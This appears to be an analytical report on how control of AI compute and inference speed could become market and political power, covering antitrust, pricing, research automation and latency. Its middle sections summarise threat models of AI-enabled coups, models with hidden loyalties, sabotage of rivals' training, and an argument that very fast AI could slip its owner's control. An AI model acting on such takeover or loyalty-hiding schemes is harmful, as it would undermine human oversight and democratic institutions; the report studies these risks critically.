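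In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and its staff published a report a year later. Sharma (2026) writes in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that the report explains how these deals bind promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. The deals also make it harder for new cloud companies and independent developers to compete. Sharma uses the report to argue that antitrust authorities should undo the larger companies' shareholdings in the developers.

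The shareholdings also give the cloud companies a reason not to harm the developers. According to Sharma, Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would damage its own investment and lose a customer that owes it more than $100 billion. Anthropic could also turn to its other suppliers.

Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers don't all protect it equally. It cannot leave the Amazon and Google agreements unless the supplier seriously breaks them. Its agreement to rent data centres from xAI, now part of SpaceX, is much looser, because from early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice. This would help Anthropic if its business shrank, but 90 days is very little time to replace a large data centre when compute is scarce.

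According to The Next Web, Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open. Nvidia was already an investor in the company, which runs a popular website where developers publish open-weight models and others download them. The purchase would give the leading GPU designer control of an important source of models that customers can run themselves. Nvidia has a good reason to keep the site open, because people who run their own models need chips, but it could also favour models that work best on its own chips.

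### Falling prices and changing leaders

There is plenty of evidence of competition among developers. OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in the 20 months after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Korinek and Vipra. The first draft of their paper, from September 2023, described a market with one clear leader. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

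The best models were also close in quality. Korinek and Vipra used a ranking based on people's choices between pairs of answers. Like a chess rating, it converts a lead of Δ points into a probability of winning:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's top model led Google's by 37 points, so people would prefer its answer only about 55% of the time. When products are this similar, competitors may keep undercutting one another until the price barely covers the running cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. In the earlier example, the price would fall to $2 per million tokens and nobody would recover the $1 billion spent on training. Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to this.

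Price cuts continued in 2026, with discounts of up to 75%. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* interprets them as a bet that most rivals will fail and that the survivors can then charge monopoly prices. It also claims that developers lose money on almost all their users. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least one leading developer does not. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after marketing and partners' fees as well.

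Prices can fall without reducing margins if running a model becomes cheaper too. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Opus 5.5, cost customers about 40% less per task than the previous version, and that the company had preserved its margins. Scarce compute probably helped. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more than its compute could supply, so it had little need to cut prices to the cost of running the model.

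The lead in capability also changes often. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models. Another model overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

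This is strong evidence against a lasting monopoly on the best model. However, the index ranks models rather than companies, so some changes in the lead may be a developer's new model overtaking its older one. The index also doesn't measure sales. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led it since 2023 came from the United States. The competition therefore helps a hospital that wants a lower price, but does little to help a foreign health ministry that fears the American government will cut off its access.

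### Who profits when developers compete?

Developers can compete with each other while relying on only a few suppliers, and their competition can make those suppliers richer. Suppose ten developers have identical models and all need compute from a single supplier. Customers will pay $5 per million tokens, and each developer has other costs of $1 per million tokens. If compute is scarce, the developers will bid its price up to as much as $4, at which point the supplier takes all the profit. With one developer and ten competing suppliers, most of the profit would go to the developer instead.

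The AI Now Institute makes a similar argument about Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which it says gain from demand for cloud services whichever developer wins and are rich enough to absorb losses in the meantime. No real supplier is as powerful as the one in the example. The large cloud companies compete for the same customers, and Google and Amazon design chips that reduce their need for Nvidia's. The co-founder of one software company told Financial Express that if he could easily move between three clouds, he could use their competition to get better prices.

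Each developer alone decides how to update its hosted model, no matter how many rivals it has. Competition makes it easier for a customer such as a hospital to leave after a bad update, but gives the customer no say in the update itself.

### Four possible markets

It is unclear how long today's mix of competition and concentration will last. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four ways the market could develop, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital developers need to build them. Gahntz, who advises the Economic Democracy Fund and is a fellow at Mozilla, wrote the scenarios to help European governments plan for several futures.

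| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers and distributors of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialist fields | Low | Firms with valuable data in particular industries |
| Big AI | No | High | The best-funded developers |

Developers clearly need a great deal of capital at present, which points to Brent Crude AI or Big AI. The evidence on whether models are interchangeable is mixed. The leader changes often, which suggests that customers can replace one model with another, as in Brent Crude AI, but Anthropic's high margins fit Big AI better. Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the enormous valuations of the leading developers.

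Gahntz argues that chip and compute providers win in all four scenarios. If so, cheap and interchangeable models would let application makers avoid depending on any one developer, but application makers would still depend on these providers. A sudden fall in demand for AI could make this conclusion wrong, since it would leave the providers with more chips than they could rent out.

### Would a crash help the largest firms?

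Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that the dominant companies could absorb their weakened rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. He compares AI with the American railroads.

US railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and annual spending peaked at nearly 5% of the economy in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026). After the financial panic of 1873, bankruptcies and reorganisations reduced the number of independent companies. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's CITP, recounts that seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track by the early 1900s. This consolidation took about thirty years and included further panics in the 1890s, so the crash of 1873 cannot explain it alone.

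AI developers have a similar weakness, because they commit to paying for compute years before they know how much customers will want. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had planned for tenfold growth. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Outside estimates of its future compute spending range from $518 billion to $807 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (International Business Times UK, 2026) notes that these estimates count different things and that the higher one does not measure fixed debts. If Anthropic could not pay, Amazon and Google would be among its largest creditors, and they would have the data centres and customers to take over its business.

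A crash would hurt the large companies as well. The value of their stakes in developers would fall, and Sharma warns that these shareholdings could spread one firm's failure to the others. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could keep using it after its developer went bankrupt, and newcomers could buy unused accelerators for less. But accelerators lose their value much faster than railroad track, so new companies would have to act quickly to benefit.

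By late November 2026, Anthropic's newly listed shares had fallen below their offer price and chip stocks were about 40% below their June peak, according to the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily's *Off the Rails* (2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive for a developer to raise money by selling stock. Amazon and Google can fund more of their spending from the profits of their other businesses, which gives them an advantage over developers that sell only AI.

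## How does more compute become more power?

Accelerators give their holder power only through what it does with them. It can train better models, run more research experiments or run more AI workers at once. It can also keep compute away from its rivals.

### Training better models

Developers have found a fairly regular relationship between training compute and capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time its developer multiplies training compute by 2.7. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 15 points if the algorithms stay the same. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

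A developer with less compute can catch up by using better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current model in just over two years.

However, new algorithms seem to help large training runs more than small ones. Another study they cite found that efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. At the slower rate, closing a tenfold gap takes nearly six years. In the extreme case, a developer with few chips could know the best algorithms and gain almost nothing from them.

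### Running more experiments

The final training run uses only a small part of a developer's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

The smaller a developer can make its experiments, the more it can run with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of a developer with as much compute for research as for training its best model. It can run one full-size experiment or a thousand at a thousandth of the size. The small ones help only if their results also hold for large models. As models grow, the same chips can run fewer experiments near full size, so a developer has to keep adding compute just to test ideas at the same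 rate.

Many of those ideas fail. The Decoder describes a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that did not work. More compute lets a developer run more experiments, but five times as many will probably bring less than five times the progress, because researchers try the most promising ideas first.

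### Running more AI workers

Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100,000 accelerators, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 30% of the time. The model needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, and each AI worker produces 50 tokens a second.

operations available each second = 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 3 × 10¹⁹

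operations each worker needs per second = 4 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 2 × 10¹³

number of workers = 3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 2 × 10¹³ = 1.5 million

This assumes that arithmetic is the only limit, but memory is usually a tighter one. To produce a token, the accelerators must read from memory the model's weights and the worker's context, which is a record of what it has read and written so far. A model that needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token uses about 200 billion weights, because each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. At one byte per weight, that is 200 gigabytes.

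Suppose eight Nvidia H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, share one copy of the model. They have 640 gigabytes in total, which leaves 440 for contexts after the model is loaded. If each context takes 10 gigabytes, the eight chips can serve 44 workers, although they could do enough arithmetic for 120. This memory limit reduces the total for 100,000 accelerators from 1.5 million workers to 550,000. The total would be lower still in practice, because each chip would have to read its full 80 gigabytes 50 times a second, which is faster than an H100's memory allows.

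A worker here means one stream of text, which may be worth more or less than an employee. It can work day and night, almost five times the hours an average American works, but it may spend those hours on a wrong approach. The company could instead run fewer workers and let each think longer. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, went from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics competition when it used more compute per problem.

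Real numbers are still much smaller. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This figure is Anthropic's own count for its most-used internal platform. The company has far more than 100,000 accelerators, but it also needs them for training, experiments and serving customers.

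### Denying compute to rivals

A developer can widen its lead by denying compute to a rival, even if its own resources stay the same. A developer with 70,000 accelerators has seven times as many as a rival with 10,000. It can raise that ratio to fourteen by doubling its own stock or by getting the rival's stock cut in half.

A rival that can't buy new chips falls behind only gradually. But if it rents its chips and the owner ends the contract, its AI workers stop at once. It still has its model weights but needs other chips to run them.

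Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) suggest in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leading developer could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors, or sabotage their training runs with cyberattacks. They think sabotage would be risky unless the government supported it or nobody could trace it. A supplier that denies compute to a competitor also loses revenue, which helps explain why xAI rented a whole data centre to Anthropic.

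### Could AI replace the people rulers depend on?

Davidson and colleagues, writing for Forethought, give the most detailed account of how an advantage in AI could become political power. Their argument about exclusive access has five steps:

1. Rulers need many people to cooperate with them.
2. Advanced AI could do those people's work.
3. One AI project could get far ahead of all the others.
4. A few people in that project could keep its strongest systems for themselves.
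5. They could use those systems to seize power.

Good historical evidence supports the claim that rulers need cooperation. Soldiers have refused to join coups, and officials have resigned rather than carry out orders. But a coup may need few supporters. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1981 coup in Ghana carried out by only ten soldiers. Such coups succeed when the rest of the army stays out of the way. Coups are rare in mature democracies, partly because soldiers there expect one another to stay loyal to the government.

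The claim that AI could do these people's work is about future systems. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They estimate that the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI by 2030. The range is wide mainly because estimates of the human brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. To replace soldiers, the company would also need capable robots, which more chips alone cannot provide.

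Three things could put one project far ahead: rising costs, a government decision to merge AI projects, and AI that speeds up its own development. Davidson and colleagues also list reasons to expect more competition. More than twenty groups have trained near-frontier models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, and others can copy or steal advances. They consider these reasons weaker than the first three. The leading project has changed often since they wrote, which is evidence against their view so far, but those changes happened before any developer had automated its research.

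Insiders already routinely have better AI than the public, because developers use models internally for months before releasing them. It is less certain that a few executives could shut out their own staff. Executives currently have a reason to share access, because researchers need the best models to do their jobs. If AI replaced the researchers, that reason would disappear, and executives could also direct more compute to their own projects. Heads of state might demand similar access on national security grounds.

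Seizing power is the most speculative step. A small group might hack military robots that a government had already deployed, but only if armies had come to rely on them. It might also build its own in secret, which would take factories, materials and time. Or it might use AI advisers to win elections and find gaps in constitutional law. That needs no new hardware, but voters, courts and officials could still resist. Davidson and colleagues also worry about models with hidden loyalties, which depend more on who controls model updates than on compute.

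Compute matters at several points in this argument, but it would produce a large, exclusive lead only if other conditions also favored the holder. The most important condition is how much AI can speed up AI research.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

Some authors worry about a feedback loop in which AI workers find better algorithms. These algorithms make the next models more capable and let the same chips run more workers, who then find further improvements.

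The loop could stall if AI researchers had plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, research labour and compute are substitutes, and careful thinking can replace many experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have to wait for chips.

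Whitfill and Wu model progress in algorithms as:

progress = θ × A^φ × F(compute, labour)^λ

A is the quality of existing algorithms, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and λ allows for waste when many researchers work at once. F combines research compute and labour, and γ is the weight it gives to compute. With the amount of compute fixed, explosive growth requires:

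| Value of σ | Relationship between compute and labour | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Complements | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | In between | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | Substitutes | φ + λ > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu think φ is unlikely to exceed 1, because if it did, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion. The result therefore depends mostly on σ. To estimate σ, they collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared each firm's compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. As compute became cheaper relative to staff, the firms bought much more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means compute and labour are good substitutes.

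The estimate fell to −0.10 when near-full-size experiments were counted instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because frontier models kept growing. The economic model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour useless without more experiments. The same data therefore suggest either that the loop could take off or that a shortage of compute would stop it, depending on which measure is used.

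The data are also weak. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and the paper assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption is harmless if the true ratio was constant, even at a different value, but a changing ratio could seriously distort the estimate based on experiments.

If research labour and compute are complements, the developer with the most chips has a lasting advantage, but progress is gradual and rivals have time to respond. If labour and compute are substitutes, a developer with fewer chips for experiments could make up the shortfall with AI systems that do research, though these would still need chips to run on. The first developer to automate its research might then get ahead suddenly.

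Human work can also hold the loop back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a limit for research in which AI can do a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited compute, research capacity cannot exceed:

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − s))

L is the capacity of the human researchers alone, and s measures how easily one research task can replace another. Here s is below 1. If s is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, unlimited compute can raise capacity to at most 4L. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100L.

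Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could keep accelerating without any extra staff or compute. They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the result is above 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. The last number, 6.5, comes from the relationship between compute and capability. One more point on the index must therefore increase research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

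Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that its Mythos model made them four times as productive, and the researchers spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, even though the survey was about Mythos, not Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times, which would give less than 3% per point.

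But an average can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that it is getting stronger and could soon sustain itself.

They also warn that the loop may work only for some tasks. AI is better at problems where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as making code run faster. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free. The total cost falls by half, and then progress stops until someone improves the other step.

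*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. METR's test fits this description. According to The Decoder, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the contest's already highly optimised training program, and they added little.

The loop can also be financial. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly already happening at individual firms. This loop favours developers that already have customers and investors, even if AI never becomes good at research.

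### What developers say about their own research

Developers report that AI is doing much more of their work, but their figures don't show how much faster their research is going. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous, Mint reported.

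Anthropic based this index on internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI carries risk. Even if people could leave that 26% entirely to Claude, the formula for human bottlenecks, with s at 0.5, limits research capacity to about 1.8 times its original level.

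OpenAI reports a similar change. In September 2026, it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports 3.1 days of agent work for each human workday, but notes that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

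Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth more than some other uses of scarce chips, though it could be wrong.

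Outsiders can check very little of this. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found the survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

Forecasts differ as well. In an August 2025 study, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor.

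### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but which they still consider "normal" technologies. They reject the idea that AI will become something like a separate, superintelligent species. On this view, an advantage in compute turns into power slowly, if at all.

One reason is that organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. Kapoor points to radiologists, who are still in demand even though AI can read scans, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A hospital has to test a new system, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

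The best reply is that a developer can use new models in its own research immediately, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do, without waiting for hospitals to adopt them. An intelligence agency can likewise use them for hacking. dkalish adds in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that profit and rivalry between the United States and China could push governments to remove obstacles. Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to the idea that one company will soon dominate the economy, but a weaker one where a small group can use AI on its own.

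A second objection is that AI companies remain subject to institutions and physical force. Kapoor argues that even very capable systems need people and institutions to give them real-world power. States control the land that data centres stand on, and their police can arrest company executives. Local opposition alone stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an Economist report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

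Davidson and colleagues reply that these checks may be too slow. Antitrust cases often take years, and a company can use its money and political influence to delay them. American law also allows monopolies that have not behaved anti-competitively. Still, a company that openly defied its government would need a way to resist soldiers and police, and today's AI does not provide one. The objection is much less reassuring when the government controls the compute, since it already commands both.

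Rivals also have compute, since no developer used more than a modest share of the world's total at the end of 2025. Davidson and colleagues agree that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had access to similar AI, because others could use their own AI to resist.

Equal amounts of compute would not guarantee equally capable AI. If research accelerated sharply, a developer that automated it a few months before its rivals could have much better models running on the same number of chips. Even rivals with enough chips to catch up would need enough time to do so. A single government might also have authority over all the leading developers, and competition among them would then do little to restrain that government.

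Narayanan warns in a set of slides that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power and make society less resilient. For example, if a government allowed only one or two trusted companies to build the most advanced AI, it would remove the rivals that might limit those companies' power.

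## When does lower latency give an advantage?

Two developers with the same number of accelerators can work at very different speeds. This difference in speed matters most for tasks in which each step depends on the one before. A developer with spare chips can run more copies of a model, but the extra copies don't help any single copy finish its steps sooner.

### Three kinds of delay

Network delay grows with distance, because light moves through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the data centre is 6,000 kilometres away, a little farther than New York is from London, the round trip takes:

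12,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.06 seconds

That is 60 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). Real cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the true figure is usually higher.

Generation speed is the number of tokens a model produces each second for one user. It depends on the model, the chips and how many users share them.

The third kind is the delay between the chips in a training cluster, which can be as short as a few microseconds (millionths of a second). Users never notice it, but it limits how far apart a developer can put the chips.

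Suppose an AI agent is looking for a fault in a hospital's software. It reads a log, decides what to check, and uses each result to decide what to check next. It makes 2,000 calls to the model, one after another, and the model produces 500 tokens per call at 100 tokens a second.

generation time = 2,000 × 500 ÷ 100 = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

delay from distance = 2,000 × 0.06 = 120 seconds, or 2 minutes

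Moving the data centre next door would save two minutes. Tripling the generation speed would save almost two hours. But the faster the model, the larger the share of the delay that comes from distance:

| Tokens per second | Generation time | Added by distance | Distance as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 2 minutes | 1% |
| 300 | 56 minutes | 2 minutes | 3% |
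| 750 | 22 minutes | 2 minutes | 8% |
| 3,000 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 26% |

Real agents also wait for the model to process its input, for the first token and for calls to outside tools, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol*. Vercel passes requests on to many developers' models, and its listing *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* gives a latency of 1.1 seconds and a speed of 84 tokens a second for the faster version of OpenAI's flagship. If every call in the example began with a 1.1-second wait, the waits would total 37 minutes, about 18 times the delay from distance.

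Waiting for tools can limit the benefit of faster generation even more. If the agent spent 2.8 hours generating text and another 2.8 hours waiting for software tests and database searches, tripling the generation speed would shorten the whole job only from 5.6 hours to 3.7.

### Who sells fast inference

Cerebras, an American chip designer, eases the memory limit on generation speed by building one processor from an entire silicon wafer, which other designers cut into many chips. Each wafer carries 44 gigabytes of very fast memory. In August 2026, Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4, a system of three wafers. It claimed that the system generates more than 4,400 tokens a second per user on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and that this is up to 30 times faster than GPUs. The comparison is Cerebras's own and uses a fairly small model. A model with 200 gigabytes of weights would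 need five wafers just to hold them.

Diario TI reported that OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to add 750 megawatts of fast inference capacity from Cerebras by 2028. That August, OpenAI announced Ultrafast, a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, according to its *Ultrafast mode preview*. The agent in the example would finish in 24 minutes at 750 tokens a second, and in more than five hours at a fourteenth of that speed. Er (2026) writes in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post on Cerebras's website, that Ultrafast runs at five times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in its own fast mode. These are best-case figures, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI did not publish enough detail to show how many requests reach the maximum.

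Other companies can buy the same hardware. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* that the cloud company Gimlet plans 100 megawatts of Cerebras capacity and aims for up to 3,000 tokens a second. Gimlet combines Cerebras's wafer-sized chips with GPUs and sends each phase of a model's work to the chip that suits it best. Its planned capacity is less than a seventh of what OpenAI has arranged.

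OpenAI also sells a cheaper way to get faster responses. According to its *Fast mode for API Customers*, pay-as-you-go customers can get up to 2.5 times the standard speed on GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, Vercel lists Fast mode at $100 per million output tokens, twice the standard price in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The agent's million output tokens would therefore cost $100 instead of $50, plus the cost of what it reads.

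Faster service costs more partly because a chip can read a model's weights once and use them to produce a token for each of many users. Serving more users at once makes each token cheaper but usually slows everyone down. A provider can therefore increase speed by spending more per token, and a provider with plenty of chips can offer more of this faster service.

OpenAI rations its fastest service. It first offered Ultrafast to selected customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew. It had not announced a price when the preview began. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes a later version for GPT-6 Astra, which was also available only to organisations OpenAI had given access.

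Fast mode is more widely available, but its speed is not guaranteed. OpenAI's *Fast mode* warns that if a customer's traffic rises too quickly, some requests may drop to standard speed, at the standard price. Once a customer sends a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises it to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half. One hospital would probably never reach this limit, but a security company responding to attacks on hundreds of hospitals might reach it when it most needed speed.

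OpenAI can exclude customers from its fastest service or set the terms for using it. Whether this gives OpenAI power over them depends on how much a delay would harm them.

### Why trading firms race for microseconds

The best evidence that tiny speed advantages can be worth money comes from financial exchanges. If the price of a stock index rises in Chicago, funds that track the index should rise in New York too. For an instant, some traders there still have offers open to sell at the old price. They race to cancel those offers, but a faster firm can buy at the old price first and profit.

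Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used exchange price data accurate to the millisecond to study arbitrage opportunities between index futures in Chicago and a fund in New York. They found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011, and that competition had shortened the opportunities without making them less profitable. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

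Price records show only successful orders, so researchers could not use them to see who had lost a race. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in 2015. These messages include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, with times accurate to the microsecond.

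"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found that trading firms raced each other about once a minute in each of the 100 largest stocks on the London Stock Exchange. The winner most often beat the fastest loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel one or two kilometres through fibre. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up around 22% of trading in these stocks. Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses.

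Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races act like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or £5 on every £100,000 traded, and that ending them would lower investors' cost of trading by 17%. They also estimated that the races involve around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. That total is less certain than the London results because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange to other countries and years.

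Exchange rules let the first firm take all the profit in a trading race. Many firms see the same public price at almost the same moment, and the exchange handles their messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges instead collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them together at one price. A lead of 10 microseconds would then matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the period.

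Language models are too slow to take part in these races. At 100 tokens a second, each token takes 10,000 microseconds, and even at Cerebras's 4,400 tokens a second, each takes 227 microseconds. A trading firm can still use a fast model to write or improve its trading programs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) quotes an employee of Jane Street, a large trading firm, who praised the service for helping programmers be more productive.

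The fast trading firms earn money from slower investors, but winning a £2 prize does not give them the power to command anyone. Speed would bring that power only if the first mover won something that the losers needed and could not get back.

### Where else might the first mover win?

Applying this to cyber defence, weapons and markets run by AI agents is conjecture, since the trading studies covered none of them.

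In cyber defence, speed matters when there is a deadline. Suppose an intruder needs an hour to copy a hospital's patient records, and the agent in the example must complete its 2,000 calls to find and block the intruder. At 100 tokens a second, the agent finishes almost two hours too late, but at 300 it finishes about two minutes before the hour is up. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI already uses Ultrafast for incident response. The model reads logs, suggests further checks and helps prepare fixes, while engineers decide what to deploy. Help Net Security gives no measure of how much damage this has prevented.

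Many security problems have no such deadline. If the hospital has to test a software fix for three days before installing it, finishing the analysis two hours sooner changes little. Attackers can use fast models too, or they can prepare an attack slowly and choose when to launch it.

A weapon that has to hit a moving target may need to react in milliseconds, but its designers have good reason to put the computer on board, because an enemy can jam a radio link. A provider of hosted models would then have little control over the weapon's speed. Faster planning might help an army surprise its enemy, but a surprise wins a war only if the enemy cannot recover. Countries put nuclear missiles on submarines, for example, so that they can still retaliate after a first strike.

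Markets run by AI agents might reward speed, as stock exchanges do. If a cloud company sold a cheap hour of compute to the first agent that asked, buyers would have a reason to pay for faster models. But the company could collect bids for a minute and sell to the highest bidder, which would probably earn it more. Fast agents would have a lasting advantage only where sellers kept selling to whoever asked first.

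Lower latency can also help when there is no race to be first, because someone who gets results sooner can try more ideas. Help Net Security reported OpenAI's claim that, with Ultrafast, research teams that might have run experiments overnight could complete several rounds in a working day. This could strengthen the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Lower latency would help much less when each experiment takes weeks of training, because it shortens only the agent's work between experiments.

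Very fast AI might also be harder for its owner to control. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 435* summarises an argument by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose company works 50 times as fast as the executive does. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, and its staff gradually learn to make decisions without asking. In the same way, the holder of a speed advantage might lose power to its own AI systems. The argument concerns AI much more capable than today's agents, which still need people to supervise them.

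### Does it matter where the data centre is?

Some people argue that location matters only for high-frequency trading. They expect chips to go wherever power is cheap and customers pay well, with users reaching them over the network. Others, including Cruzes, argue that providers want data centres close to their users so that responses arrive sooner. Cruzes rates inference as only moderately easy to move because it must stay near demand. He says that only work without a deadline, such as analysing large batches of data overnight, moves easily. His ratings are qualitative, and he works for a company that sells network equipment, although he wrote the paper independently.

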